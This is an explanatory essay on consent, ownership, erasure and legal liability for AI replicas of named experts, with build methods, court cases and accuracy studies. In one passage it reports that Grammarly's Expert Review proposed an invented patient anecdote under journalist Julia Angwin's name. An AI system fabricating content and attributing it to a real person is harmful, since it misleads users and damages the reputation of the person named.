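# Consent, Ownership and Erasure in AI Replicas of Human Experts

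## What an expert replica is and how one is built

An expert replica is a conversational AI system that answers questions as one identifiable person would, or with that person's judgement. A builder makes the replica from the traces of this source person, meaning recordings, transcripts, emails, code reviews, publications and other records of how they think and work. An operator, who may be a different company, offers it to users. Employers usually want a replica because people who retire or resign take their tacit knowledge with them, which is the know-how they use every day but have never written down and might struggle to state. In *Expert Mind*, a paper about the energy industry, Cervera (2026) argues that manuals, standard procedures and shadowing all miss this knowledge.

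A search tool over the same documents returns passages that the person wrote, while a replica composes new sentences, including answers to questions nobody ever asked the person. Most of the legal and ethical problems come from these new sentences. Some systems that look like replicas work more like search tools. The Shoah Foundation's *Dimensions in Testimony* lets visitors question a recording of the Holocaust survivor Pinchas Gutter, but the software only matches each question to the nearest answer he gave on camera. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) points out that it can't answer where no recording exists. This limit is also a protection, because Gutter spoke every word. A lookalike avatar copies a face, a voice or a way of moving. The ABBA holograms that perform in London are avatars of this sort, and people don't go to them for advice. A replica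 can have a cloned voice, but it works just as well in plain text.

Ethicists use a wider term, "digital duplicates", for all of these. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm defined digital duplicates in 2024 as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". A duplicate is partial because it copies only some of a person's attributes, and semi-autonomous because it can act without the person steering it. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Nyholm, narrows the term to AI simulations of individual minds, a meaning closer to an expert replica. Both definitions leave open how good the copy is. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of models that imitate survey respondents, treats every such copy as lossy by design, because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

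In an invented example, an employer asks to build an AI replica of Ana, an engineer near retirement, from 30 hours of recorded interviews, her work emails and her published papers. The interviews required her participation. Her emails exist whether or not she agrees to the replica, and they also contain her colleagues' words. Anyone can read the papers.

### Retrieval over stored traces

Every method starts from a general language model, which a large AI company has already trained on an enormous body of text. The builder can add what is particular to Ana in two ways: by sending text about her with each question, or by changing the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The crudest version of the first is to send everything. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) gave a model each participant's interview transcript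 and survey answers and asked it to react to advertisements as that participant, without further training. Thirty hours of speech is roughly 270,000 words, though, and sending all of it with every question is slow and expensive.

In Cervera's design, interviewers record the expert in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and ask how she decides in typical situations, so Ana's 30 hours would take twenty to thirty sessions. She also thinks aloud while working through real or simulated faults, which brings out habits she might never mention in an interview. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recordings, and the builder adds reports, emails and annotated procedures after filtering out personal identifiers. A language model then extracts factual claims, criteria for decisions, patterns that signal an anomaly, and lessons learned. Ana checks these before they go into the store. Retrieval sends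 only the relevant part of the store to the model.

Next, a program converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It saves the item and its embedding in a database with labels for source, date and confidence. When a junior engineer types a question, the system converts the question the same way, finds the few items with the closest embeddings, and passes them to a general model, which writes an answer that cites them.

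Nothing about Ana enters the model's parameters. Her knowledge is kept as stored text, with copies spread across the recordings, transcripts, extracted items, embeddings and labels. Cervera therefore wants an expert's erasure request to cover the database, its index and everything derived from them. With the components he prefers, a cloud storage company would hold the files, a database company would hold the embeddings and an AI company would receive the questions, so deletion would involve at least three suppliers besides the employer. The design is still a proposal without results, and Cervera extrapolates its forecast of 78 to 85 per cent accuracy on factual claims from comparable systems.

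Interviews also depend on how well the expert can explain her work. Ana's emails may help because they record what she decided. According to *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models can recover some tacit knowledge from experts' decisions. If so, her employer could use the emails to learn things about her work that she never chose to tell anyone.

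### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The builder prepares pairs of a prompt and a desired output, then trains the model further until it tends to produce something like the desired output when given the prompt. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) did this with 30 living authors. Each prompt described the content of a passage and asked for an excerpt of a set length in the author's voice, and the desired output was the original passage. A builder could treat Ana's emails the same way, pairing a summary of each problem with the reply she sent.

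Fine-tuning a model on a person's writing is cheap and works well for style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI imitations of famous authors with imitations by writers who held or were taking graduate degrees in creative writing. When the model was only prompted, readers with the same training strongly preferred the human versions. After the model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, they picked the AI text as the closer match in style about 74 per cent of the time, and the size of the author's output made little difference within the range tested. The median cost was $81 per author. The study shows that Ana's employer could make a model sound like her for very little money, but it used only literary excerpts of at most 450 words and did not test whether a model would diagnose a fault as she does.

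After fine-tuning, Ana's contribution is stored across the model's weights, so nobody can find her remark about a particular valve and delete it. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch.

Deleting everything a replica learned from an expert can be much easier than deleting one item. Builders often leave the original model's parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter. In *Large Behavior Model* (2026), which models shoppers rather than experts, the trainable part was about 0.42 per cent of the parameters. If Ana has her own adapter, the employer can delete that file and leave the general model as it was. But *Large Behavior Model* trained individual adapters only for shoppers with at least 300 examples, and otherwise trained one per customer segment. If Ana shared an adapter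 with five colleagues, deleting it would also remove what it had learned from them.

Fine-tuning also has practical drawbacks. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), GPT-4.1 became worse at following instructions after researchers fine-tuned it on survey data. If a supplier owns the model, the altered parameters usually stay on the supplier's computers. OpenAI will restrict new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A customer who quotes the company's notice in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* adds that existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base model. A replica of this kind can therefore stop working on a date that neither Ana nor her employer chose.

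### Written instructions

The remaining method turns the person's way of working into instructions in ordinary prose. These are usually stored as a skill, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes as a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, starts with only the name and a short description of each installed skill. It loads the full file when the skill seems relevant to a task, and opens any other files in the folder as needed. Because Ana can read her knowledge line by line as text, a skill is the easiest kind of replica to inspect and correct. It is also the easiest to copy, since a folder of text can be sent by email.

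Builders can derive the text from interviews and work records or from public sources. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a platform from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, takes the first approach. It processed 1,576 source files from 20 practitioners, including a mediator of workplace injury disputes, into 23,024 individual experience records. It then consolidated these into 13,113 organisational assets such as rules, constraints, negative examples and skills. This consolidation matters for anyone who may want to withdraw, because one asset can rest on several cases and the platform combines experience across practitioners. Ana could identify her own records, but a rule based on her records and those of two colleagues would not belong to any one of them alone.

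The evidence that distilled text works better than simply looking things up is mixed. On the Kupas team's own scoring of 177 questions, a general model averaged 70.63, the same model with retrieval over the raw records 79.75, and the full system with its skills 89.58. I would not want Ana's employer to rely on these figures alone, since the company designed the system, the tasks and the rubric. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, tested skill files that his tool compiles from the public work of four well-known experts. On 20 obscure questions about the experts' documented positions, the skill files scored 20, a plain keyword search over the same pages 15 to 17, and a model without sources at most 10. Twenty questions are too few to separate the skill files from keyword search. His tests of judgement were inconclusive because the model scored at least 94 per cent even without a file.

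Kassis's comparison also suggests that a general model can already hold some of the knowledge of an expert with a large public record, before anyone builds a replica. He had the model write profiles of the four experts from memory. Judges found these at least as recognisable as the sourced profiles, although the profiles from memory misstated a documented position on three or four of the 20 questions. If the model already holds some of what is in Ana's papers, deleting her skill file will not remove it.

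### COLLEAGUE.SKILL, from traces to files

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the best-known system of this kind, open-source software from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The project began as a response to the problem of teammates leaving. People in Chinese offices came to speak of "distilling" a colleague, a term borrowed from training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Humans Distilled* (The World of Chinese, 2026) reports that in five days the project gained over 6,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

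The user first provides an alias for the target person, a few optional profile details and the traces. The software can import messages from Slack and from the Chinese office platforms Feishu and DingTalk, WeChat exports, email archives, PDFs and screenshots, and stores them in a local folder. The user also picks a preset. The colleague preset concentrates on work practice, the celebrity preset adds research on public sources, and the relationship preset handles private messages. Zhou and colleagues call for stronger consent and local control when private messages are used.

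Two sets of prompts then go over the same material. The capability track extracts working methods, standards and rules of thumb. For a software engineer, that might be a habit of checking authentication, input validation and exposure of sensitive data before lesser problems. The behaviour track extracts how the person talks, pushes back and deals with others. Zhou and colleagues keep the two apart because persona systems often muddle factual knowledge, judgement and tone. The split has an ethical use as well, since an employer who only needs Ana's review criteria can leave her manner of speaking out of it. The output is a folder:

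| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| work.md | Procedures, standards and heuristics, for people to edit |
| persona.md | Style, manner of interaction, boundaries and the correction log |
| SKILL.md | Both tracks combined, for the agent to load |
| work_skill.md | The capability track alone |
| persona_skill.md | The behaviour track alone |
| manifest.json | Installation details |
| meta.json | Version, provenance and number of corrections |

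Users correct the replica in ordinary language. If someone objects that "he would not say that", the software logs the scene, the wrong behaviour and the right one. If the objection concerns the work itself, the software rewrites the matching section of work.md, or adds a new section if none matches. Before either change, it archives the current version so that a user can roll back a bad correction. Afterwards, it raises the version number and regenerates the other files.

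The archive, however, makes erasure harder. If Ana has a sentence removed, it stays in the earlier version until someone deletes it, and the raw traces remain in the local folder. The software also doesn't require corrections to come from the person it describes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can build in the editor's bias, and that lawful use of sources, consent and full redaction all need separate review.

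On 28 May 2026 the project had about 18,500 GitHub stars, and its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Zhou and colleagues present these numbers only as a sign of distribution. They leave to future studies whether the skills reproduce anyone faithfully or improve the work people do with them. The project has since changed its name to Distilly, according to a copy of the project page credited to its creator, titanwings.

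### Who commissions the replica

Replicas built from the same files can raise different problems depending on who commissioned them. If Ana commissions a replica of herself to answer routine questions after she retires, her consent to its creation is hardly in doubt. Her difficulties are with the builder and operator, whose terms determine what else they may do with her material. Kozlovski and Makhortykh mention another example of self-commissioned replicas, Zoom's plan for digital twins that users could send to meetings in their place.

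In the invented case the employer commissions the replica, as with the replica of an engineer at the Chinese search company Baidu. An employer already holds many of the traces a replica is built from and pays the person whose agreement it needs, so it is harder to tell whether that person agreed freely. The World of Chinese reports that some companies go further and require staff to package their own work as skills.

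A stranger can build a replica of an expert without the expert's cooperation or private records. Kassis's tool takes a name and builds a file from public sources in about seven minutes. Grammarly's Expert Review, which gave writing feedback under real experts' names, also drew on people who had not signed up for it. Kassis writes that public material is not consent, and he calls it an unresolved defect of his own project that the people in his gallery cannot review, correct or remove their files.

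### The bodies of law involved

Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs the use of personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It covers Ana's voice and emails, as well as information about the colleagues her emails mention. Copyright protects the wording of her papers and messages, but not the facts, ideas or methods in them. In many countries, it gives employers the rights to what staff write as part of their jobs. Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential, but under the general skill and knowledge rule, an employer cannot claim an employee's ordinary skill and experience as a trade secret. The right of publicity, mainly a matter of US state law, lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. Civil-law countries protect similar interests,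 along with reputation and dignity, as personality rights. China's Civil Code devotes a whole book to these rights.

How a replica is built affects which of these laws matters most. A retrieval store of Ana's transcripts contains her own sentences, so copyright is clearly relevant. A skill file that restates her methods in new words may contain none of her sentences, but it is still personal data if it identifies her.

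Contract law lets the parties settle much of this themselves. Cervera recommends that, before the first recording, the expert and the organisation sign a licence stating whether the extracted knowledge is work made for hire, a contribution the expert licenses, or property they own jointly.

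## When a published expert must be asked first

A licence like the one Cervera recommends assumes that the builder needs the expert's cooperation, but anyone can read Ana's published papers without it. Suppose a maintenance-software company that has never met her uses them to build a chatbot called "Ask Ana" and sells it to customers. Whether it needs her permission depends more on its use of her name than on its use of her papers. In most places a builder may read a living expert's public work and use the ideas in it. In New York and California, and probably in many other places, it needs the expert's consent to sell new answers under her name. In the EU, data protection law also applies, even if every source is public.

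### The arguments on each side

Nobody owns an idea or a way of reasoning. A young engineer can read all of Ana's papers, adopt her method of diagnosing a failing pump and charge clients for that advice throughout his career, and he owes her at most a citation. A company could hire him to do this, so it seems reasonable for it to build software that does the same job. The software could also reach people who will never be able to afford an expert. *A New Kind of AI Copy Can Fully Replicate Famous People*, a POLITICO article from late 2023, describes a chatbot of the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Its builder, Yukun Zhao, wanted to help people in China, where confidential therapy is very hard to get.

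A ban on named replicas might achieve little, since general chatbots already imitate experts on request. In TechRadar's *‘The feature was not a good feature’*, the journalist Lance Ulanoff prompted Google's Gemini to critique a news story as he would, then as Nilay Patel of The Verge, then as Stephen King, and got a detailed critique each time.

Shishir Mehrotra, who runs Superhuman, the company that owns the writing assistant Grammarly, has added an argument about credit. *Sloppelgängers* reports that when Patel asked what he should be paid for the use of his name, Mehrotra replied that people should be attributed if their work is used. Most scholars would agree with that as a general rule. Ana would be worse off in one respect if a tool used her method without naming her than if it named her.

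But a citation credits Ana with something she wrote, which a reader can look up, while a replica credits her with a sentence generated to answer a customer's question. If the sentence is wrong about the pump, the customer blames Ana, who doesn't know the conversation happened. The young engineer gives advice under his own name and answers for his own mistakes. Tim Wu, a legal scholar who worked on competition policy in the Biden administration, told POLITICO that using AI to impersonate people without permission is unethical and "close to body snatching".

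The access argument has a similar weakness, because people who can't afford an expert are also badly placed to judge whether a bot has correctly guessed what the expert would tell them. A builder can give them the expert's ideas, with references, without pretending that the expert is speaking. Zhao acknowledged that Seligman has "a big brand name" and that his endorsement would bring in users.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

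The best-documented dispute of this kind is *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a proposed class action that the journalist Julia Angwin filed in federal court in New York on 11 March 2026. It concerns Expert Review, which commented on users' drafts. Expert Review did not hold conversations, but it composed new advice, as a replica does.

Superhuman launched Expert Review in August 2025 for customers on its $12-a-month plan. According to Angwin's complaint, the software told users that it was "finding experts to review your piece" and then that it was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a line about her career. Short comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared beside the draft with her name attached. A user who clicked on one saw a longer suggestion, a note that the "suggestion is inspired" by the expert, and a button to insert sample text. Other experts included Stephen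 King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission. Some of the experts were dead, and different rules apply to replicas of the dead, including the chatbots of the Chinese education adviser Zhang Xuefeng.

In her newsletter post *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) describes advice the software gave in her name. One suggestion concerned a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' private information to Facebook. The software proposed replacing the first sentence with an anecdote about a patient named Laura, whom it had made up. An investigative reporter who invented a patient would probably lose her job, so the software had put Angwin's name on advice that went against her expertise.

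Nobody disputes that Superhuman used the names. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) found no sign that the company had asked any of the people listed. Angwin also alleges that Superhuman designed the tool to make users believe the experts were involved, that it used hundreds of names, and that it earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included the feature. Mehrotra replied that people used the feature very little. Angwin alleges that Grammarly analysed her work and inferred what advice she would give, whereas Mehrotra said the tool drew on public information from other companies' language models. If he is right, Grammarly may have needed only Angwin's name in a prompt, and no file on her.

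Superhuman disabled the feature on the day of the lawsuit. Mehrotra told Times Higher Education that the company had announced the withdrawal before Angwin filed. He apologised but called her legal claims "without merit". He has since described a replacement that experts could opt into for a share of the revenue. Judge John G. Koeltl has the case, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). No report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

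### Seligman, Perel and Robbins

Zhao, who had been Seligman's graduate student, built "Ask Martin" in two months with a team in Beijing and Wuhan, using 15 of Seligman's books. Seligman, then 81, found out when Zhao emailed him. He shared the chatbot with friends and family to see whether it gave advice as well as he did, and he came to regard it as a legacy. The case gives only weak support to builders who would rather not ask, though it is the most encouraging example they have. Other companies later asked Seligman for licences, and he refused because "I don't know you. I don't trust you." He accepted Zhao's replica because they were longtime friends, which would also have made it easy for Zhao to ask first. If Seligman had objected, US law would have given him little help against a team in China.

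Alex Furmansky, a Californian entrepreneur, built a replica of the psychotherapist Esther Perel from her podcasts to counsel himself through a heartbreak. He blogged about it, and a friend sent her the post. POLITICO describes her as having accepted the bot, but her representative told the magazine that she had not endorsed it or waived her right to sue. Builders shouldn't treat an expert's silence, or even good humour, as permission.

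Tony Robbins, the motivational speaker, did sue. YesChat, a site with subscriptions from $8 to $40 a month, offered bots called "Talk to Tony Robbins" and "Tony Robbins GPT", while Robbins was already selling an authorised clone of himself for $99 a month. Maddaus (2025) reports in *Tony Robbins Sues Over Unauthorized AI Chatbots* that he filed in federal court in San Diego on 26 June 2025, claiming trademark infringement, false advertising and breach of California's right of publicity. He asked for at least $10 million. The companies behind YesChat first failed to respond, then agreed to a judgment requiring them to stop, destroy all copies of the unauthorised content and pay $1 million, according to the mediator Shraga (2026) in *Why generative AI litigation in Hollywood is ripe for mediated settlement*. The outcome gives a rough idea of what such a claim can cost, but it doesn't bind any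 later court because the parties agreed the terms.

Angwin learned about her replica from another journalist's newsletter two days before she sued, and she says there is still no public list of the people Expert Review used. People can't opt out of something they haven't heard of, which is a practical reason for builders to ask first instead of offering an opt-out.

### What a publicity claim requires

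California's courts recognise a right of publicity as well as the one in the state's Civil Code. Angwin's complaint lists the four things a person must prove under the court-made version:

1. The defendant used the person's identity. "Ask Ana" plainly does. Leaving out the name is not always enough, because courts have also found liability where a product points unmistakably to one individual, according to the lawyer Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. A bot advertised as the engineer who led a famous accident inquiry could identify Ana just as well.
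2. The defendant appropriated the name or likeness to its own advantage. Selling subscriptions is the clearest case.
3. The person did not consent.
4. The person suffered an injury. Angwin alleges lost payment and lost control over her name. Robbins could point to the price of his own clone. Ana, whom nobody has ever offered a licence fee, would find a financial loss harder to prove.

The list does not include deception, so a builder can be liable even if every customer knows that Ana had nothing to do with the product. The person does not have to be famous either.

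Section 3344 of California's Civil Code covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without prior consent. New York's Civil Rights Law makes it unlawful to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. If the use was knowing, a jury may add exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, to any compensation. Neither statute lists writing style or a way of diagnosing faults, so a text-only replica that doesn't identify the person it is based on probably falls outside both.

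Two voice actors sued Lovo, a company that sells AI voices, alleging that it sold clones of their voices. Lovo argued that New York's 1909 law did not cover AI copies of living people, because the state had recently added protection for digital replicas of dead performers. In July 2025, federal judge Oetken (2025) ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss every claim in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*. He rejected Lovo's argument and let the publicity claims continue, as Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains, but did not decide whether Lovo had broken the law.

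Schneider counts more than 30 states with a publicity statute. Most courts apply the law of the state where the named person lives, so a builder that names hundreds of experts has to satisfy the laws of many states.

### The usual defences

Grammarly described its suggestions as "inspired" by experts, and according to TechRadar, its fine print made clear that the real people were not taking part. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, called this position "just garbage" in Times Higher Education, because the names were there to make the feedback more credible. Schneider expects US courts to look at the overall commercial impression, and the University of Ottawa's *Online writing tool Grammarly facing lawsuit over AI expert review tool* makes a similar prediction about Canadian consumer law. A clear disclaimer is still worth having because it protects users and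 should help against a false advertising claim, but it helps much less against a publicity claim, where the plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

Free speech is a better defence for some replicas. New York's statute generally doesn't reach news, commentary, satire or creative work. GZERO Media's *DonBot is ready to debate* describes how Hensel, a candidate for Congress, built a chatbot of his opponent Don Beyer in 2024 to stand in for Beyer at a debate. Beyer had not given permission, but Hensel could argue that he was commenting on a sitting politician during an election. A company selling engineering advice has no comparable defence.

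California courts ask whether a work adds "significant creative elements" to the person's identity. The test comes from a 2001 case in which an artist lost after selling T-shirts with plain charcoal portraits of the Three Stooges. The builder of "Ask Ana" could argue that every answer is new text. But a replica is meant to be as close to Ana as possible, and customers pay for the resemblance, so a more accurate replica is more like the charcoal portraits.

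Online companies often rely on Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most liability for content that other people supply. A federal court in California considered this defence on 7 May 2026 in *Judge v. Academia*, which the law professor Goldman describes in *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230*. Academia, a website where scholars share papers, sells a service that tracks citations. It emailed users that a paper by a professor named Judge mentioned them, and invited them to pay to see it. Judge sued over the use of his name. The company said it was only passing on true information he had supplied. The court held that, on the facts he alleged, Academia had put his name into its own advertisement and so had helped to develop the unlawful content.

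An operator whose own software composes the answers is probably in a weaker position than Academia, which reported a true fact. A site that only hosts replicas its users upload has a better argument, but it could lose the protection by using the experts' names in its own advertising.

Academia also tried to hold Judge to its terms of use, which would have sent the dispute to private arbitration. It pointed to a Google screen he had clicked through in 2015, a Google login in 2022, and tens of thousands of visits to pages that linked to the terms. The court found no clear agreement in any of them. After he sued, the company changed its terms to allow the use of members' names in advertising and required everyone to click "Agree". The court cancelled the effect of that change on people who might belong to the class, because the company had misled them about their rights. The ruling leaves room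 for consent through a properly designed sign-up, though New York would still require it in writing. Most published experts whose books and papers are on a builder's reading list have no account with the builder and have not agreed to any terms.

### What copyright adds

Ana or her publisher could object under copyright law if the replica repeated long passages of her papers. Copyright gives her little protection against new sentences that merely sound like her. In the Lovo case, the judge dismissed the copyright claims over voices that imitated the actors in new recordings. Canadian courts may decide differently. According to the University of Ottawa commentary, there is a strong but untested argument that a company infringes copyright if it trains on protected works and then sells a product designed to reproduce their distinctive manner.

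How the builder obtained the text matters too. When authors sued the AI company Anthropic, a California judge accepted its defence of fair use, which allows certain unlicensed copying under US law, for some of its uses of books but not for pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Shraga points out that another judge in the same courthouse reached a similar result on fair use in a case against Meta, but by different reasoning, so predictions are risky. Robbins avoided the question by leaving copyright out of his lawsuit, although he accused YesChat's makers of copying his seminars.

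Ana may also not own the copyright in her papers, since academic authors often sign it over to a journal. The journal could then license the papers to the builder without consulting her, though the licence would not cover the use of her name. Recorded interviews raise separate copyright problems because two people speak in them.

### Newer laws on digital replicas

Legislators have responded mostly to fake voices and faces, so the new rules fit a text-only expert replica poorly.

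The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and a procedure for having unauthorised ones taken down. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025. Schneider noted in March 2026 that it had not passed, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. The Act would help Ana if "Ask Ana" spoke in a clone of her voice, but state law would still govern a chatbot that only writes.

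Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 2024, extended the state's protection of name and likeness to the voice, including AI simulations of it. It also allows claims against people who distribute tools made mainly for producing unauthorised copies, so a builder of voice replicas can be liable just for supplying the software.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending its copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. This proposal, too, focuses on how a person looks and sounds. The government planned to bring it into force on 31 March 2026. Builders would need to confirm whether parliament has adopted it, and with what changes, before relying on it.

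Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a chatbot to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, which the Act defines in terms of images, audio and video, must disclose that it is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. They protect customers who might mistake "Ask Ana" for Ana, but a company could comply fully without asking Ana or telling her about the product.

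### A short test

A builder working from public material can get most of the way with three questions about the planned product.

The first question is whether users will know whose expertise it is. If the product states the expert's name, or gives enough hints to identify them, the expert counts as named. The second is whether the product quotes the expert or invents statements. Kaag spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind, whose software gives readers his actual words, under contract and with attribution. That costs far more than prompting a model with his name, but he has said everything the product attributes to him. The third is whether anyone gains commercially from the name. A free bot that attracts customers to a paid service counts as commercial, and Schneider warns that some states define trade broadly enough to cover a company's internal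 tools.

| Planned product | Must the builder ask first? |
|---|---|
| Unnamed, using the expert's ideas, free or sold | Usually not, if it got the texts lawfully and doesn't copy their wording. It should still cite its sources. |
| Named, quoting short published passages with references, free | Usually not. Long quotations need the copyright owner's permission. |
| Named, quoting, sold | Yes, if the name helps to sell it. *Judge v. Academia* shows that even a true statement can be a problem in an advertisement. |
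| Named, inventing answers, free | Yes, as a matter of ethics. The legal risk is lower for satire and political comment and higher for advice. |
| Named, inventing answers, sold | Yes, in writing, before launch. |

"Ask Ana" belongs in the last row. It would move to the first row if the company removed Ana's name and every hint of her identity, and offered a pump-diagnosis tool that cited her papers among others.

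## Getting informed consent from the expert

The makers of "Ask Ana" didn't ask Ana for her consent, but her own employer can. Suppose that it does, that she likes the idea of younger engineers learning from her, and that she could refuse without any effect on her pay, her pension or her last months at work. Many employees couldn't, and the pressure on them is a separate problem. Ana still wouldn't know what she was agreeing to, because no machine has ever answered questions in her name.

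### Why an interview release is not enough

Interviewers usually ask people to sign a release, a short form that lets the interviewer record, edit and publish the conversation. This works because the form covers words the person has already spoken. Ana would know roughly what she had said, could have declined a question, and could point to the recording if an editor distorted her answer.

A replica produces answers that the expert never gave. Suppose Ana tells the interviewer that she checks the seal first on the plant's older pumps. Two years later, a technician asks about a pump the plant bought after she left, and the replica replies that Ana would start with the seal. Nobody can check this against the interview, because she never considered the question. Vague wording in the consent form makes the problem worse. If Ana agrees to let her employer use the interview "for training", she probably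 pictures a video for new staff, while the software team may picture adjusting an AI model's parameters.

Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, argues that holding information about someone does not give permission to simulate them. His example comes from *Star Trek*. An engineer, Geordi La Forge, consults the technical records of Leah Brahms, a colleague he has never met, and then has the ship's computer simulate her to help him fix a fault. He had every right to read the records. But the simulation also chats with him, he becomes attached to it, and when the real Brahms comes aboard he treats her as if they already knew each other. She finds the program and is furious. Young calls what La Forge gained "relational access", meaning access to an interactive stand-in for a person. His objection applies even to a poor simulation, because it still trades on a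 real person's identity.

California has turned part of this idea into law. AB 2602, which took effect on 1 January 2025, applies to contracts for personal or professional services, so it reaches other professions as well as the actors whose union campaigned for it. A contract term that permits a digital replica is unenforceable for new performances if all of the following are true:

- The term allows a replica of the person's voice or likeness to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
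- The contract has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly deals with replicas.

The replica term doesn't need to describe the uses if they fit the rest of the contract and the basic character of the original recording. If that term is unenforceable, the rest of the contract still applies.

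This statute would give Ana little protection. It defines a digital replica as a highly realistic electronic version of someone's voice or visual likeness, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that only writes. An employer might also argue that a replica launched after her retirement does no work that she would otherwise have done. And someone with a lawyer can still sign a vague term. Even so, the rule about specific descriptions is worth copying, because an honest builder can follow it by writing one sentence. Ana could picture the use from "written answers to maintenance staff at our two plants about pump faults", but not from "any digital use in all media".

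### What the evidence shows about accuracy

Ana also needs to know how good the replica is likely to be. The best-known test on a real expert used the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave his permission. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on Dennett's writings. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so someone guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Twenty-five specialists in his work were right 51 per cent of the time, but the researchers had expected 80 per cent. On two of the questions, the specialists chose one particular machine answer more often than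 Dennett's own.

The experiment measured whether the model could pass for Dennett, not whether it was right about his views, and he would not have endorsed some of its answers. For Ana, the worst combination is a replica that sounds like her when it is wrong. Her junior colleagues would be much less able to notice than the specialists were, and members of the public who took a similar test did little better than chance. GPT-3 is also very weak by 2026 standards, so the specialists' 51 per cent is no guide to how often people would catch a current model. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* advises builders to get the person's permission and to be cautious about releasing a model even then.

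*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations of ordinary people with those people's own answers. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 US adults each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person.

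The second round matters because people don't always agree with themselves. The study's early headline, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still cites, was that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. It is easy to misread this as 85 per cent correct. In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a new analysis with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, which gives the plain figures:

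| Way of predicting a person's survey answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing the most common answer in the sample every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

After two hours of conversation, the simulation's accuracy was about halfway between that of always guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency in repeating their answers. This is a real gain, but much smaller than "85 per cent" suggests.

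The interviews didn't help predict people's choices in the economic games, which involved deciding how much money to share or risk. No simulation predicted those choices better than assuming that everyone had made the average choice. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews bring out the values people express without showing how they act when something is at stake. Ana, too, might describe the inspection she believes in, even if she did something quicker on a night shift when the plant was losing money. Her emails could show what she did that night.

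The study also found that the transcripts stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but let the model infer the answer to about four in ten more. For example, one participant never said whether he had a boss, but he mentioned being a student, so the model could infer that he probably didn't. Anyone who agrees to an interview for a replica is therefore also agreeing to guesses about things they chose not to discuss. If Ana talked about pumps for thirty hours, a model could probably guess what she thinks of her managers.

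When the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The study tested survey answers rather than engineering judgements, but an employer that wants 20 years of Ana's emails should still have to show why one year of them isn't enough.

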